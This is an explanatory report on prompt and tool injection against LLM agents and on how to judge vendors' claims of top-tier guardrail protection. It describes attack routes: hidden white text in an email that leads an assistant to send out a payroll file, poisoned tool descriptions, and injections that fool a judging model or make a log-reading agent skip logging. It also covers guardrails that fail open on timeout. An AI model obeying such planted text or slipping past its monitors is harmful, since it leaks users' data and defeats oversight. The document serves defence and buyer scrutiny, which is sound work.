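# Claims of top-tier prompt-injection defence and the evidence for them

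## Prompt injection, tool injection and the checks around an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, a program that generates text. The attacker writes text that the model will take in during its normal work, and that text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company that runs the software). Programmers have known about the problem since September 2022. It was mostly a curiosity while the models only wrote text, but it became serious when companies let them read mail, open files and make payments. Some vendors now say that their AI service has top-tier defence against it, and they often cite automatic checks that inspect every task the system hands out and every request it makes to a model.

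### One email, from inbox to stolen file

In a hypothetical example, Dana, who works in accounts, uses an assistant that can read her mailbox, search the company's shared files and send mail. Every morning it summarises her new messages. One of them looks like a supplier's question about an invoice, but below the signature is a paragraph in white text on a white background, which Dana won't see, containing a request to send the latest payroll file to an address outside the company.

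The assistant fetches the mail. The model receives the text of every message without its colour, so it reads the white paragraph along with the rest. It produces a request to search the shared files for payroll, then a request to send an email with the file attached, and then a good summary of the morning's mail. Dana reads the summary and gets on with her day. The attacker didn't have to guess a password or find a bug in the mail server, because Dana's company had already given the assistant every permission the attack needed.

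An assistant like this is an *agent*: a language model in a loop that can call tools and act on what they return. A tool is any function that the surrounding program will run at the model's request, such as "search files" or "send mail". Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, describe the usual loop as a cycle of reasoning, action and observation that repeats until the task is done. *AttriGuard* (2026), a paper on one proposed defence, puts the same loop into symbols. At step *t* the model works from a context

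$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the agent's past actions and the $O$ terms are its observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. If the output contains tool calls, the program runs them and starts another step; if not, the loop stops and waits for the user.

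Dana wrote $T_u$. The attacker's way in is the supplier's message, which is inside $O_1$, the result of the first tool call. From the second step onwards, every action depends on both $T_u$ and $O_1$.

### One sequence of tokens

Because the model receives Dana's words and the email in the same form, it doesn't simply treat the first as orders and the second as material. A language model takes in one long sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each step, the program builds this sequence from the operator's instructions, Dana's request and the tool results, using a fixed format called a chat template. The template puts a marker in front of each part to label it as system, user or tool text. Hofer and colleagues point out that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model's architecture doesn't separate them, and the same internal machinery processes the request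 and the white paragraph.

The markers have some effect, since developers train models to give more weight to text with a trusted label. But this learned tendency can fail. To study how it fails, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that measure, from a model's internal state, which role the model assigns to a stretch of text. They found that style affected the assigned role more than the label did. Injected text that sounded like a user was in the same region of the model's internal representation as real user text. The degree of confusion predicted whether an attack would work before the model had generated any tokens.

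Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the subject from the start, highlights a result from the write-up by Ye and his co-authors. When they reworded the injected text so that it lost the style of the trusted role, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, though a person would read both versions as saying the same thing. Their main attack forged the model's own reasoning, which is a more unusual trick than a fake invoice, so the percentages don't carry over to Dana's inbox. However, they report that the mechanism extends to ordinary injections against agents.

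Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the program pastes it into its own command and runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. When Willison first wrote about prompt injection, he hoped for the same kind of fix, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots and still followed instructions in the data slot. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on current architectures.

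In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C, a technical director there, argued that SQL injection can be fixed because SQL has a distinction between instructions and data that a fix can enforce. A language model, he wrote, only predicts the next token, so the known defences (training, marking the data, detecting attacks) try to impose a distinction that the technology lacks. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper that an outsider may always be able to talk into misusing its privileges. On this view, a defender can make attacks less likely and limit the damage, and a buyer should be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

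### Where the term came from and what it covers

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained a different instruction, even when the prompt warned it about tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) named the attack after SQL injection and explained that it mattered because developers were already building products by adding users' text to their own instructions. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers got it to produce nonsense and threats. In a follow-up on 16 September, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted that he could beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable defence against prompt injection.

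Those early cases were all *direct injection*, where the attacker types into the system and overrides the operator's instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect injection*, where the attacker plants text that the model will later pick up, and the user is the victim. They showed that it worked against Microsoft's Bing Chat, where invisible text on a web page could steer the model while a user was viewing the page. They also described assistants that read email, access personal data and send mail, which is Dana's situation, and noted that a mail assistant could spread an injection to other people's inboxes like a worm. Compared with other attacks on machine learning, this one took little skill or money and almost no knowledge of the model.

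Indirect injection can occur wherever software reads text written by strangers. David C's example is a CV with hidden text that asks the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, a technical director at the security firm Check Point recounts how attackers used a free-text field in their web traffic to ask not to be logged, and how an agent reading the logs for signs of attack complied.

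*Tool injection* is prompt injection carried by a tool's description or by the result a tool returns. Dana's email counts, since it reached the model through the mail-reading tool. The description is the less obvious route. An agent has to know what its tools do, so the program puts their descriptions into the context before work begins, and whoever writes a description can use it to give the model instructions in every task that follows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Among the suspicious servers it flagged for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means planting instructions in a tool. This figure doesn't show how common bad servers are in general.

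*Jailbreaking* is a different attack, in which the user tries to get the model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. It need not involve a third party or a stolen file. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, is that if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted text together, it isn't prompt injection.

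Not everyone separates jailbreaking from prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, OWASP's 2025 risk list and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Pillar, itself a vendor, also observes that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" on their product pages without saying which kind they mean. A buyer should ask, because a filter that catches users requesting forbidden recipes may not catch an injected instruction written as a polite paragraph about payroll.

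### Where the problem stands in 2026

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of security risks, dates the latest edition of its Top 10 for language-model applications to 3 August (OWASP, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third year running. According to SC Media, the next two risks were sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires.

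Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking rests mostly on opinion. Cyber Security News reports that a vote among practitioners made up roughly 75% of the ranking and incident data the other 25%. The data covered 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the list on raw incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had mostly found easier ways in. The ranking is good evidence of what security people worry about and spend money on, but weak evidence of how often the attack succeeds.

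There is less doubt that the problem remains open. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, June 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who called it an unsolved architectural problem because a model's input is a single token sequence, with no reliable way to enforce privileges inside it. Fogel also works for Pillar Security and so has a commercial interest, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre, which has none, had reached the same diagnosis six months earlier. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from September, concludes that published defences partially reduce the risk but offer no general solution. It adds that the studies are hard to compare because they use different agents, attacks and definitions of success.

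Defences can reduce prompt injection even though the problem is unsolved. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a training method from researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. Against two small models that the team trained this way, off-the-shelf injections succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of 40 cases that the team had chosen as weak spots. A defence can therefore work very well against existing attacks but noticeably less well against a persistent attacker.

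OWASP therefore advises designing the system as if an injection will eventually work, and restricting what the model can then do. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, similarly recommends enforceable controls around what AI systems can "access, decide and do" in the September announcement from OWASP (2026).

### Dispatches, internal calls and guardrails

So far Dana's assistant has been one model in one loop, but commercial systems are usually more complex. If she asks for a report on all of last month's suppliers, the system may pass the invoices to one sub-agent and the payment records to another. An *agent dispatch* is the step at which a system hands a task to an agent or sub-agent, such as "read these forty invoices and list the totals". The idea dates back to early agents. Greshake and colleagues mention systems in which a central model plans the work and calls on other models for parts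 of it.

An *internal model call* is a request that a system makes to a language model without the user seeing it, for example to plan, summarise or judge. Dana's assistant might call a small, cheap model to shorten a long email thread before passing it to the main model. Willison's notes of May 2025 include a real example, quoting Anthropic's statement that its Claude 4 models used an additional, smaller model to summarise their longer chains of reasoning, which happened about 5% of the time.

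Both steps give an injection more places to spread. If the small model copies the payroll request into its summary, the main model receives it reworded, from a source inside the system, and without the white letters or the odd sender. A check on incoming mail alone would have only one chance to catch it, which is a sensible reason for promising to check every dispatch and every internal call.

A *guardrail* is a check around a model that can block, change or flag what goes in or comes out. It may be a rule in ordinary code, such as one that stops any attachment from leaving the company until Dana has clicked "approve". It may be a classifier, a smaller program trained on examples of attacks, which scores each incoming email and holds back the suspicious ones. Or it may be a second language model instructed to look for manipulation.

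These checks differ in how easily an attacker can get round them. The approval rule applies whatever the email says. A list of forbidden phrases is also fixed, but David C warns against relying on one, since there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. A second language model copes better with rewording but has the same weakness as the first, because it also takes in the attacker's text as tokens. Willison's first post included an example by Marco Buono of an injection with an extra line addressed to the detector, which then reported no problem.

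### Two rates, and what they count

People measure attacks and guardrails with two percentages. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed. If an attacker sends Dana's assistant 100 poisoned emails and five of them get a file out, the rate per attempt is 5%. But the attacker had one goal, the payroll file, and reached it. If each email had an independent 5% chance, 20 of them would be enough to succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. (Real attempts are not independent, since an assistant that ignores a message once will often ignore its twin.)

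Published results show the same gap. Hofer and colleagues ran automated attacks on agents in simulated workplaces and counted a success only when the agent carried out the attacker's action. Against GPT-5, the best method had an attack success rate of about 5%. With four independent attempts at each case, at least one succeeded in 30% of cases. Four attempts with an average success rate of 5% can produce a success in at most 20% of cases, so the two figures must measure somewhat different things. This is a good reason to check what any such rate is a share of.

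Raw totals are even more misleading, because they can count many attacks on the same task. One of the attack tools in the PIPETTE research produced 7,132 working attacks, which broke 385 of 560 practice tasks (68.75%), an average of more than 18 attacks per broken task.

Guardrails reduce the rate of successful attacks. Willison's 2025 notes reproduce a table in which Claude Opus 4 resisted 71% of injection attacks without its safeguards and 89% with them. He called one attack in ten getting through "still really bad" and said that in application security even 99% would be a failing grade. Such a strict standard is reasonable because attackers can choose which attacks to repeat.

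The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail wrongly flags. If Dana's company receives 10,000 ordinary emails a day, a rate of 1% means 100 of them are held back daily, and someone will soon ask for the filter to be made less strict. Neither the false positive rate nor the attack success rate means much without the other, because a guardrail that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

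Even together, they don't measure the work lost when a detector correctly blocks an email the user needs. An email carrying an attack can also contain the invoice number Dana is looking for. Help Net Security describes a detector, PromptGuard, that discards any email or document it flags. Under one attack on a small model, it blocked slightly more than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. Those blocks were correct, so the false positive rate doesn't include the lost work.

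## What a vendor promises by declaring a top tier

The company behind Dana's assistant might put this on its website: "Top-tier protection against prompt and tool injection, with layered guardrails on every agent dispatch and every internal model call." A web search found no vendor using the full wording, so the sentence is best treated as a composite of claims that vendors do make. They publish tiers, detection percentages and statements that they check every call, and a buyer who reads a few product pages can easily combine these into one claim.

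It's hard to say what would make a vendor's claim of "top-tier" defence false. If a malicious email tricks the product into leaking a payroll file, the vendor can answer that no defence is perfect and that "top-tier" never meant unbeatable.

### The five parts of the claim

Read generously, the sentence contains five promises, and a vendor can keep some of them while breaking the others.

*Coverage* means every route has a check. For Dana's assistant, the routes include incoming mail, shared files, tool descriptions, the summary a small model writes for the main one, and the task the system gives the sub-agent that reads invoices.

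*Execution* means that the checks run. A check can sit on the right route and still time out, crash or be switched off.

*Resistance* means that attacks mostly fail. A guardrail may read the white paragraph in the supplier's email, on time, and judge it harmless.

*Containment* means a successful attack does limited harm. For instance, the model may fall for the payroll request but have no way to send an attachment outside the company.

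*Upkeep* means that all this stays true after changes, such as a new model, a new tool, or a filter that someone loosened because it held back too much mail.

The words about layered guardrails describe coverage and, at a stretch, execution. "Top-tier protection" suggests resistance, but the sentence doesn't connect the guardrails to resistance. A list of forbidden phrases that ran on every call would make the coverage claim true but add very little resistance.

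### Tiers that rank features or effort

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a guardrail service with two tiers, Classic and Standard. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced Standard, the newer tier, which handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages, compared with Classic's three. A comparison table in AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* adds that Standard allows longer definitions of forbidden topics (1,000 characters against 200) and can detect prompt leakage. For prompt attacks, the table lists Standard as "More robust than Classic tier" and Classic as "Established performance", but it gives no attack success rates or false positive rates.

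AWS defined this scale, and both tiers are its own products. A customer could refute the ranking by running the same attacks against both tiers and finding that Classic did better. But even if Standard clearly did better, that wouldn't show how often it fails. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as "user prompts" with certain aims. Dana's poisoned email came from a stranger, so her company would also have to ask whether the filter checks fetched mail.

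AWS isn't misleading its customers here. It presents the tiers as a choice between feature sets and advises customers to try Standard on noncritical work before moving everything over. A problem would arise if another company built an assistant on the service and told its own customers that they were getting "the highest tier" of protection.

A maturity model ranks effort instead. *Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), by Digital Applied, an agency that audits AI agents, describes twelve layers of defence and four tiers, from "tier-1 baseline to tier-4 frontier". For record-keeping, a tier-1 team has a log that nobody can edit. At tier 2, any tampering would show. At tier 3, the team can replay an agent's decisions from the recorded inputs, and at tier 4 it can do so even after the model has changed. An inspector could check each of these measures, and they would be useful after an incident,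 but a tier-4 assistant could still send Dana's payroll file to a stranger and keep a complete record of doing so.

Digital Applied does make a claim about resistance. It says an attacker must get past five to seven controls before any sensitive action, and writes, "Each control is bypassable; the conjunction is not." It offers no test results for this. Five checks that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss about 0.03% if their misses were unrelated, but 20% if they all missed the same attacks. Its layers combine text filters, ordinary code and human approval, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between, and only a test of the whole stack could measure it.

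### A detection percentage

CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, the product page for a system that monitors AI agents on a company's computers, advertises "99% Detection efficacy of prompt attacks". A footnote attributes the figure to "internal benchmark testing". The page mentions coverage of more than 200 attack techniques, but it doesn't specify which attacks were in the benchmark, how many there were, who wrote them or which version of the product was tested.

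The missing false positive rate matters most, because a vendor could honestly advertise 99% efficacy whether its detector flags 1% of harmless mail or 0.01%. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 emails reaching Dana's company each day carry an attack. Either detector will catch nearly all of them, but the first will also give the security team about 100 false alarms a day, or ten for every real one, while the second will give it about one a day.

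The number is precise, but an outsider could hardly refute it. If Dana's company tried its own attacks and the product caught 80%, CrowdStrike could truthfully reply that its benchmark used different ones. The attack rates that model developers publish also depend on who attacked what, and how many times.

The US version of CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian* gives no percentage but is more specific about coverage. The product can enforce policy inside "supported agents", five of which are named, and support for Linux and cloud workloads is "coming soon". In December 2025, by contrast, CrowdStrike (2025) announced its Falcon AIDR product as the first unified platform that "secures every layer of enterprise AI". The list of supported agents is more useful to a buyer than the slogan, because a company whose agent isn't listed knows to ask about it.

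### "Every call" and its exceptions

Arthur's *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap* has the published wording closest to the composite. The AI-monitoring company describes checks that run "before every single LLM call". Because these checks delay every request, Arthur wants them to be fast, and it suggests fixed text patterns for personal data and rule-based checks for injection. Checking every call increases the pressure to use faster checks, even if they are easier to evade.

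Microsoft makes a similar promise for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. Microsoft (2026) says its security product, Defender, determines whether each action "should be allowed or blocked before execution". However, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real-Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025), if the monitoring system doesn't respond within one second, the agent treats the action as approved. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported the same rule for Defender two months later. Microsoft may have changed the rule since.

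Letting an action through when its check times out is defensible, because otherwise an outage in the checking service would stop every agent in the company. But a buyer who reads "each action" is unlikely to guess that an action goes ahead if its check is late. The system can send every action for checking and still run some before the check finishes, and it would take a log of timeouts to know how often.

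For coding agents on a user's own machine, Microsoft's *AI agent runtime protection overview* lists three things that Defender inspects: the user's prompt, the tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. Defender can do this only if the agent supports hooks, which are points in its loop where outside software can intervene. The list omits the agent's internal model calls, such as a request to summarise a long file.

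AWS makes another promise in its documentation for AgentCore, a set of services for running agents. It writes that it intercepts and evaluates every agent action "through Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway". That wording limits the promise, because an agent with its own direct connection to a mail server can act without going through the gateway. Within that limit, the claim is strong. On its security blog, AWS calls the gateway "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent" and adds that customers can verify it independently of the application's code. One forbidden tool call that passed the gateway would disprove the claim.

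TrueFoundry, which sells its own gateway, is unusually open about exceptions. *Prompt Injection Defense at the Gateway* describes four points where guardrails can attach: text going into the model, text coming out, a tool call before it runs, and the tool's result. It discloses that output checks don't run when the model streams its answer word by word. The setting it recommends for most live traffic blocks violations but lets requests through when the guardrail itself fails. A guardrail on every route also doesn't guarantee that each route is checked for injection. The first code sample attaches an injection detector to the model's input but only a personal-data filter to tool results, although a later sample adds a detector there as well.

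TrueFoundry also advises readers to avoid "blocks all prompt injection" claims. It would be a mistake for a buyer comparing brochures to mark the company down for these admissions, because a competitor that writes only "every call" also has to decide what happens on a timeout but hasn't disclosed its decision.

### A mode that promises containment

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode makes a fairly modest promise. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) presented it in February for organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode switches off or restricts features that an attacker could use to get data out. Agent mode and deep research are unavailable, and browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so that "no live network requests leave OpenAI's controlled network". OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning that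 ordinary code outside the model enforces them and applies them the same way whatever text the model reads.

This is a containment claim, and a single live request from the browsing tool would refute the sentence about network requests. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, also states the mode's limits. An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and spoil an answer. OpenAI "does not guarantee" that no data will escape. The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and a personal user can turn it off for one chat.

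In company workspaces, administrators also decide which connected apps stay on. If Dana's administrator still let a mail app send messages, Lockdown Mode might not protect the payroll file. OpenAI advises administrators not to allow such actions unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the effects.

OpenAI introduced a second label, "Elevated Risk", at the same time. It marks certain features, such as network access in Codex, whose dangers the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address. OpenAI will remove the label "once we determine that security advances have sufficiently mitigated those risks". The warning is useful, but removing it would imply that the feature is now safe enough, and users couldn't check that claim because OpenAI has published no attack rate or other threshold for removal.

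### The composite sentence, rewritten

A vendor who wanted to be held to the composite sentence could replace it with five statements like these. The product and all the numbers are invented.

1. **Coverage.** "In version 4.2, with the mail-reading, file-search and send-mail tools on, a guardrail inspects every user message, tool description, tool result, agent dispatch and internal model call. We don't cover tools that customers add themselves."
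2. **Execution.** "In September the checks returned a verdict within two seconds on 99.98% of those steps. When a check returns nothing, version 4.2 stops the step."
3. **Resistance.** "An outside team that knew our design, but could only send emails, had 200 attempts at each of 60 goals, such as making version 4.2 try to mail out the payroll file. It reached three goals. At the same settings, our guardrails wrongly flagged 0.4% of 20,000 ordinary emails."
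4. **Containment.** "We then turned the guardrails off and had the model obey the attacker. In 500 attempts no attachment left the company, because ordinary code asks the user to approve each one. The attacker could still falsify summaries."
5. **Upkeep.** "We repeat these tests before any change to the model, tools or guardrail settings goes live. If the outside team reaches more than five of the 60 goals, we withdraw this statement."

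The attack success rate in the resistance statement depends on whether it is calculated per goal or per attempt. Three goals out of 60 is 5%. But the team had up to 12,000 attempts, so a vendor could divide three by 12,000 and advertise, from the same test, that its product stops more than 99.9% of attacks.

Even 5% is a loose estimate. If the 60 goals were a random sample of what attackers want, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 1% to 14%. But the sample wouldn't be random, because the testers would have picked the goals. With the rewritten claim, a buyer can at least see where the uncertainty is and ask for more goals, more attempts or a better-informed attacker.

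### What US advertising law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a rule that bears directly on claims like these. In a policy statement that remains a basic text on the subject, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The rule applies to what an advertisement implies as well as to what it says outright. A company that publishes first and looks for evidence afterwards has already broken the law, even if the claim turns out to be true. (The FTC may take later evidence into account when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order to seek.)

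How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect. When an advertisement mentions a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much. By the same logic, a vendor whose footnote cites internal benchmark testing should have benchmark results that support the footnoted number.

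Puffery is exempt. The advertisers' trade body ANA (2024) describes it as obvious hyperbole and other unmeasurable claims, but warns that a statement can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond the Guardrail Trap* (2025) calls the company's product "the world's most comprehensive AI security platform". A lawyer could plausibly defend that superlative as puffery, and perhaps a bare "top-tier" too.

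Unlike "top-tier", the phrases "99%" and "every call" fit the usual description of an objective claim. Venable's *Inside the Ad Law Tool Kit*, a guide to advertising law for supplements, foods, devices and cosmetics, describes objective claims as generally concerning measurable or otherwise verifiable attributes. "Top-tier" starts to look like a summary of test results when it is printed beside such claims.

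The FTC's case against Evolv shows how the rule works for detection products. Evolv sells scanners that use AI to find weapons on people entering schools and stadiums. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate was 50%, according to the FTC. Vendors of injection detectors face the same trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, and they can hide it in the same way, by advertising the detection rate at one setting and the false alarm rate at another.

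The complaint also concerned Evolv's evidence. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) recounts that Evolv had advertised validation by a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the testers to remove negative findings from the report. The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy or the results of any testing, and lets certain schools cancel their contracts. Evolv disputes the allegations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) reports that the company admitted no wrongdoing, paid no monetary relief and said that the FTC hadn't challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology.

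Workado's case is closer to CrowdStrike's claim because it also involved a percentage. The company advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), an analysis of the proposed settlement, the FTC alleges that the underlying model could classify only academic writing accurately, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text its accuracy was around 53%, little better than a coin toss. A detector's score can fall that far when the material changes, so a buyer can learn little from an injection benchmark with undisclosed contents.

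The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC says the order lets Workado make claims about effectiveness only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring thinks the standard for such evidence in AI is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

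Both cases ended in settlements, and neither product defended against prompt injection, so they are only a guide to how the FTC might treat a tier claim. The general rule is also of limited help to buyers, because a vendor must hold the evidence but doesn't normally have to show it to customers. The proposed Workado order went further, requiring the company to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. If every guardrail vendor had to do that, buyers could find public answers to most of the questions they now have to ask.

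### The vendors' case for secrecy and short labels

Vendors have a reasonable argument for withholding some of this. Digital Applied recommends that companies treat their collection of test attacks like a password and never publish it. The attacks work, or once worked, against real systems. Publishing them also makes them less useful as a test, because developers can then train the next model to pass without making it any safer against new attacks.

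That argument applies to the attack texts and perhaps a detector's exact settings, but not to the number of attempts, the attacker's access, the product version or the false positive rate. None of the five rewritten statements contains a usable attack. If a buyer needs to see more, the vendor can let an outside assessor examine the collection under a confidentiality agreement, provided the assessor is more independent than Evolv's allegedly was.

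Buyers also need short labels. Dana won't read a test report before turning on a feature, and a purchasing department comparing thirty products can't study thirty reports. OpenAI sensibly standardised its Elevated Risk label so that users would get the same guidance wherever they meet a risky feature. A short label works when somebody has fixed its meaning in advance and readers can look it up. Outside schemes, such as the levels in OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard or the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, are meant to supply such meanings. A vendor that invents its own tier can also do this by linking "top tier" to a page that lists the attacker, the version, the tools, the number of attempts and the error rates.

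## Design documents: how a pipeline checks every dispatch and model call

A design document is the easiest evidence for a vendor to offer. It shows where the checks sit, what each one inspects and what happens when one flags a problem, so it is mainly evidence of coverage. Suppose Dana's company asks for one and receives the table below. The design is invented, but most of its checkpoints appear in real vendors' published designs.

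| Checkpoint | What it inspects | By what | On a flag | On a timeout or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Each tool's name, description and parameters | Rule: must match the approved copy | Tool stays off | Tool stays off |
| User's request | Dana's typed words | Classifier | Assistant declines | One retry, then the task stops |
| Agent dispatch | The task and the tools that go with it | Rule for the tools, judging model for the task | Dispatch stops | Dispatch stops |
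| Tool results | Text of fetched mail and files | Classifier | A notice replaces the item | A notice replaces the item |
| Internal model calls | Mail or file text going in, then the reply | Classifier, before and after | The call stops, or its reply goes no further | The call goes ahead |
| Proposed tool calls | The tool, its arguments and the conversation so far | Rule, then judging model | Dana must approve | The call doesn't run |
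| Final answer | The text Dana will see | Rule for secrets and links, then classifier | A notice replaces the answer | Dana gets the answer with a warning |

### The supplier's email in the pipeline

The program loads the tool descriptions before Dana types anything. A rule compares each one with the copy the vendor approved. A fixed comparison works well here because descriptions seldom change and any difference is worth checking.

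Dana then asks for a summary of her new messages and a list of unpaid invoices. The classifier correctly passes her request, since the attack is still in her mailbox. The main model plans the work and dispatches "read the new messages and extract the invoices" to a sub-agent. A rule then confirms that the sub-agent gets only the mail-reading tool, and a judging model compares the task with Dana's request. If injected text had already reached the main model, this comparison might reveal an extra errand about payroll.

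The sub-agent fetches the mail, and the check on tool results is the first to scan the white paragraph. If the classifier flags it, Dana sees a notice instead of the supplier's message. If the classifier misses it, the system has a small model shorten the long thread, with a check before and after the call. The mail server is busy that morning and both checks time out, but in this design the call goes ahead anyway. The main model then receives a summary that lists the payroll request as an action item.

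Now the main model proposes to search the shared files for payroll and email the result to an outside address. The check on proposed calls has more information than the earlier checks because it can compare the action with the conversation. Dana asked for a summary, which doesn't require sending payroll to a stranger. The rule about outside attachments would stop the email even if the judging model approved it. The output check runs last and can keep a password or suspicious link out of Dana's summary, but it can't recall an email that has already been sent.

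The information available to a check depends on who runs the agent's loop. *Securing AI agents*, Matsuzaki's demonstration for the monitoring company Datadog, runs one attack against two agents. A user asked for a summary of a bug report, and hidden text in the report told the agent to fetch a dummy secret. Amazon's service ran the first agent's loop, so the developer could add checks only inside the function that carried out each tool call. That function received the call's parameters but not the user's request or any earlier context. A check there could scan what the tool returned but couldn't determine whether the call made sense.

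In the second agent, the developer ran the loop and placed checks at four points, each with access to the whole conversation. The checks passed the user's request and the call that fetched the report, then flagged the report, the call that requested the secret, the secret and the final answer. Matsuzaki had turned blocking off in both agents to watch the attack run to its end. Datadog sells the checks in the second agent and also wrote the attack, so the demonstration is useful evidence about where to place checks but not about how often they catch attacks.

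The sample code for the first agent also shows that a box labelled "guardrail" on a diagram can stand for very different behaviours. If the check fails, the function withholds the text when blocking is on but lets it through in detection-only mode. If no guardrail is configured, the function returns the text unchecked, without an error. TrueFoundry also offers an audit setting that only logs what the guardrail would have done. It recommends this setting for the first two weeks to measure false positives, which is sensible, but the guardrail blocks nothing during that time.

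### Complete mediation and the reference monitor

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for such designs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, *complete mediation*, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including accesses during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also sceptical of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

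*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) had already described a mechanism that would do this. The US Air Force wanted to store both secret and unclassified material on one computer, even though some users might be hostile. Anderson's panel recommended a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The panel required that the monitor always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse and test completely.

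GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check when the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, was working on the user's behalf. Anderson considered the argument that the supervisor was itself the reference monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

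Checking every call satisfies only the requirement that the mechanism always be invoked. A classifier or judging model can run on every call and still be neither tamper-proof nor small enough to verify.

Fooling a judging model is a form of tampering, even though the attacker leaves its code and learned parameters unchanged. A judging model is open to prompt injection just as the main model is, and an attacker who gets it to follow instructions in the email has in effect replaced its program for that verdict. Classifiers don't follow instructions in this way, though an attacker can still look for wording that they score as harmless.

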